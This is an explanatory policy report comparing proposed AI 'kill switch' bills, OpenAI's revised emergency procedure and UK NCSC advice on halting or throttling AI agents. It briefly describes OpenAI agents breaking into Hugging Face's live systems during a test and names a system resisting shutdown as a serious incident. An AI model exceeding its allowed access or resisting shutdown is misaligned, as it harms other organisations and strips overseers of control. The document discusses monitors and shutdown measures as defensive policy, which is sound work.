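The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the policy that comes closest to including throttling. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on July 23. It was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*.

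| Measure | Stopping | Slowing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | Companies must be able to stop a model, cut off users and shut the system down | The government must consider requiring it |
| Senate bill, announced in September 2026 | An "emergency button" for shutting systems down | None mentioned in IT Brew's description |
| OpenAI's revised emergency response | Staff pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | None |
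| UK National Cyber Security Centre's interim advice, August 2026 | Organisations should be able to halt agents immediately | None in the published accounts |

The House bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from selling access to an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. A company that used such a system only for itself would not be covered. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require the stopping powers, but it would only have to consider requiring graduated measures. These include throttling a model's speed, users' access to it or its share of computing power, and moving a service to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

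Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the department could order companies to shut down or slow their models. The bill's emergency clause does not mention slowing, but it allows any order "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident, which could include an order to slow a model. That order would work only if the company had already built a throttle, which the bill does not guarantee.

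The emergency power also applies only after a serious incident, so it could not interrupt one that was still developing. Under the bill, serious incidents include at least ten deaths, $100 million in damage, and a system resisting shutdown. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill excludes anything that happens in "structured testing". That could exclude the Hugging Face incident, although the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents reached another company's live systems.

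A company could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours. The request would not suspend the order, and it would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also go to court. The bill has no clause on when an order ends, so it has less provision for restarting than even the simplest trading halt.

OpenAI's revised procedure relies on an AI monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning for signs of danger. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By contrast, the test on June 27 continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also building tools to end a test if nobody responds, and says it will decide in advance who can approve a restart. It estimates that the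 new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but this is OpenAI's own assessment, made with hindsight.

The procedure could leave agents running at full speed for up to an hour while people decide. In the earlier example, that was long enough for requests to grow tenfold. If software cut the agents to a tenth of their speed as soon as the monitor raised an alert, they would do only six minutes of normal work in that hour, and a false alarm would disrupt their work less than if the software had paused them. Anthropic's monitoring includes a limited form of this. It can delay a risky action while it alerts a person, according to Axios.

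The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published its advice on agentic AI on August 20, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, and plans to replace it with formal guidance. The centre says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug", as quoted by Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Stopping the agent's own program may not be enough, so the centre also advises being able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model. It suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are available to watch. California may add its own rules, since Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered experts to recommend measures including emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models, according to Gulf News.
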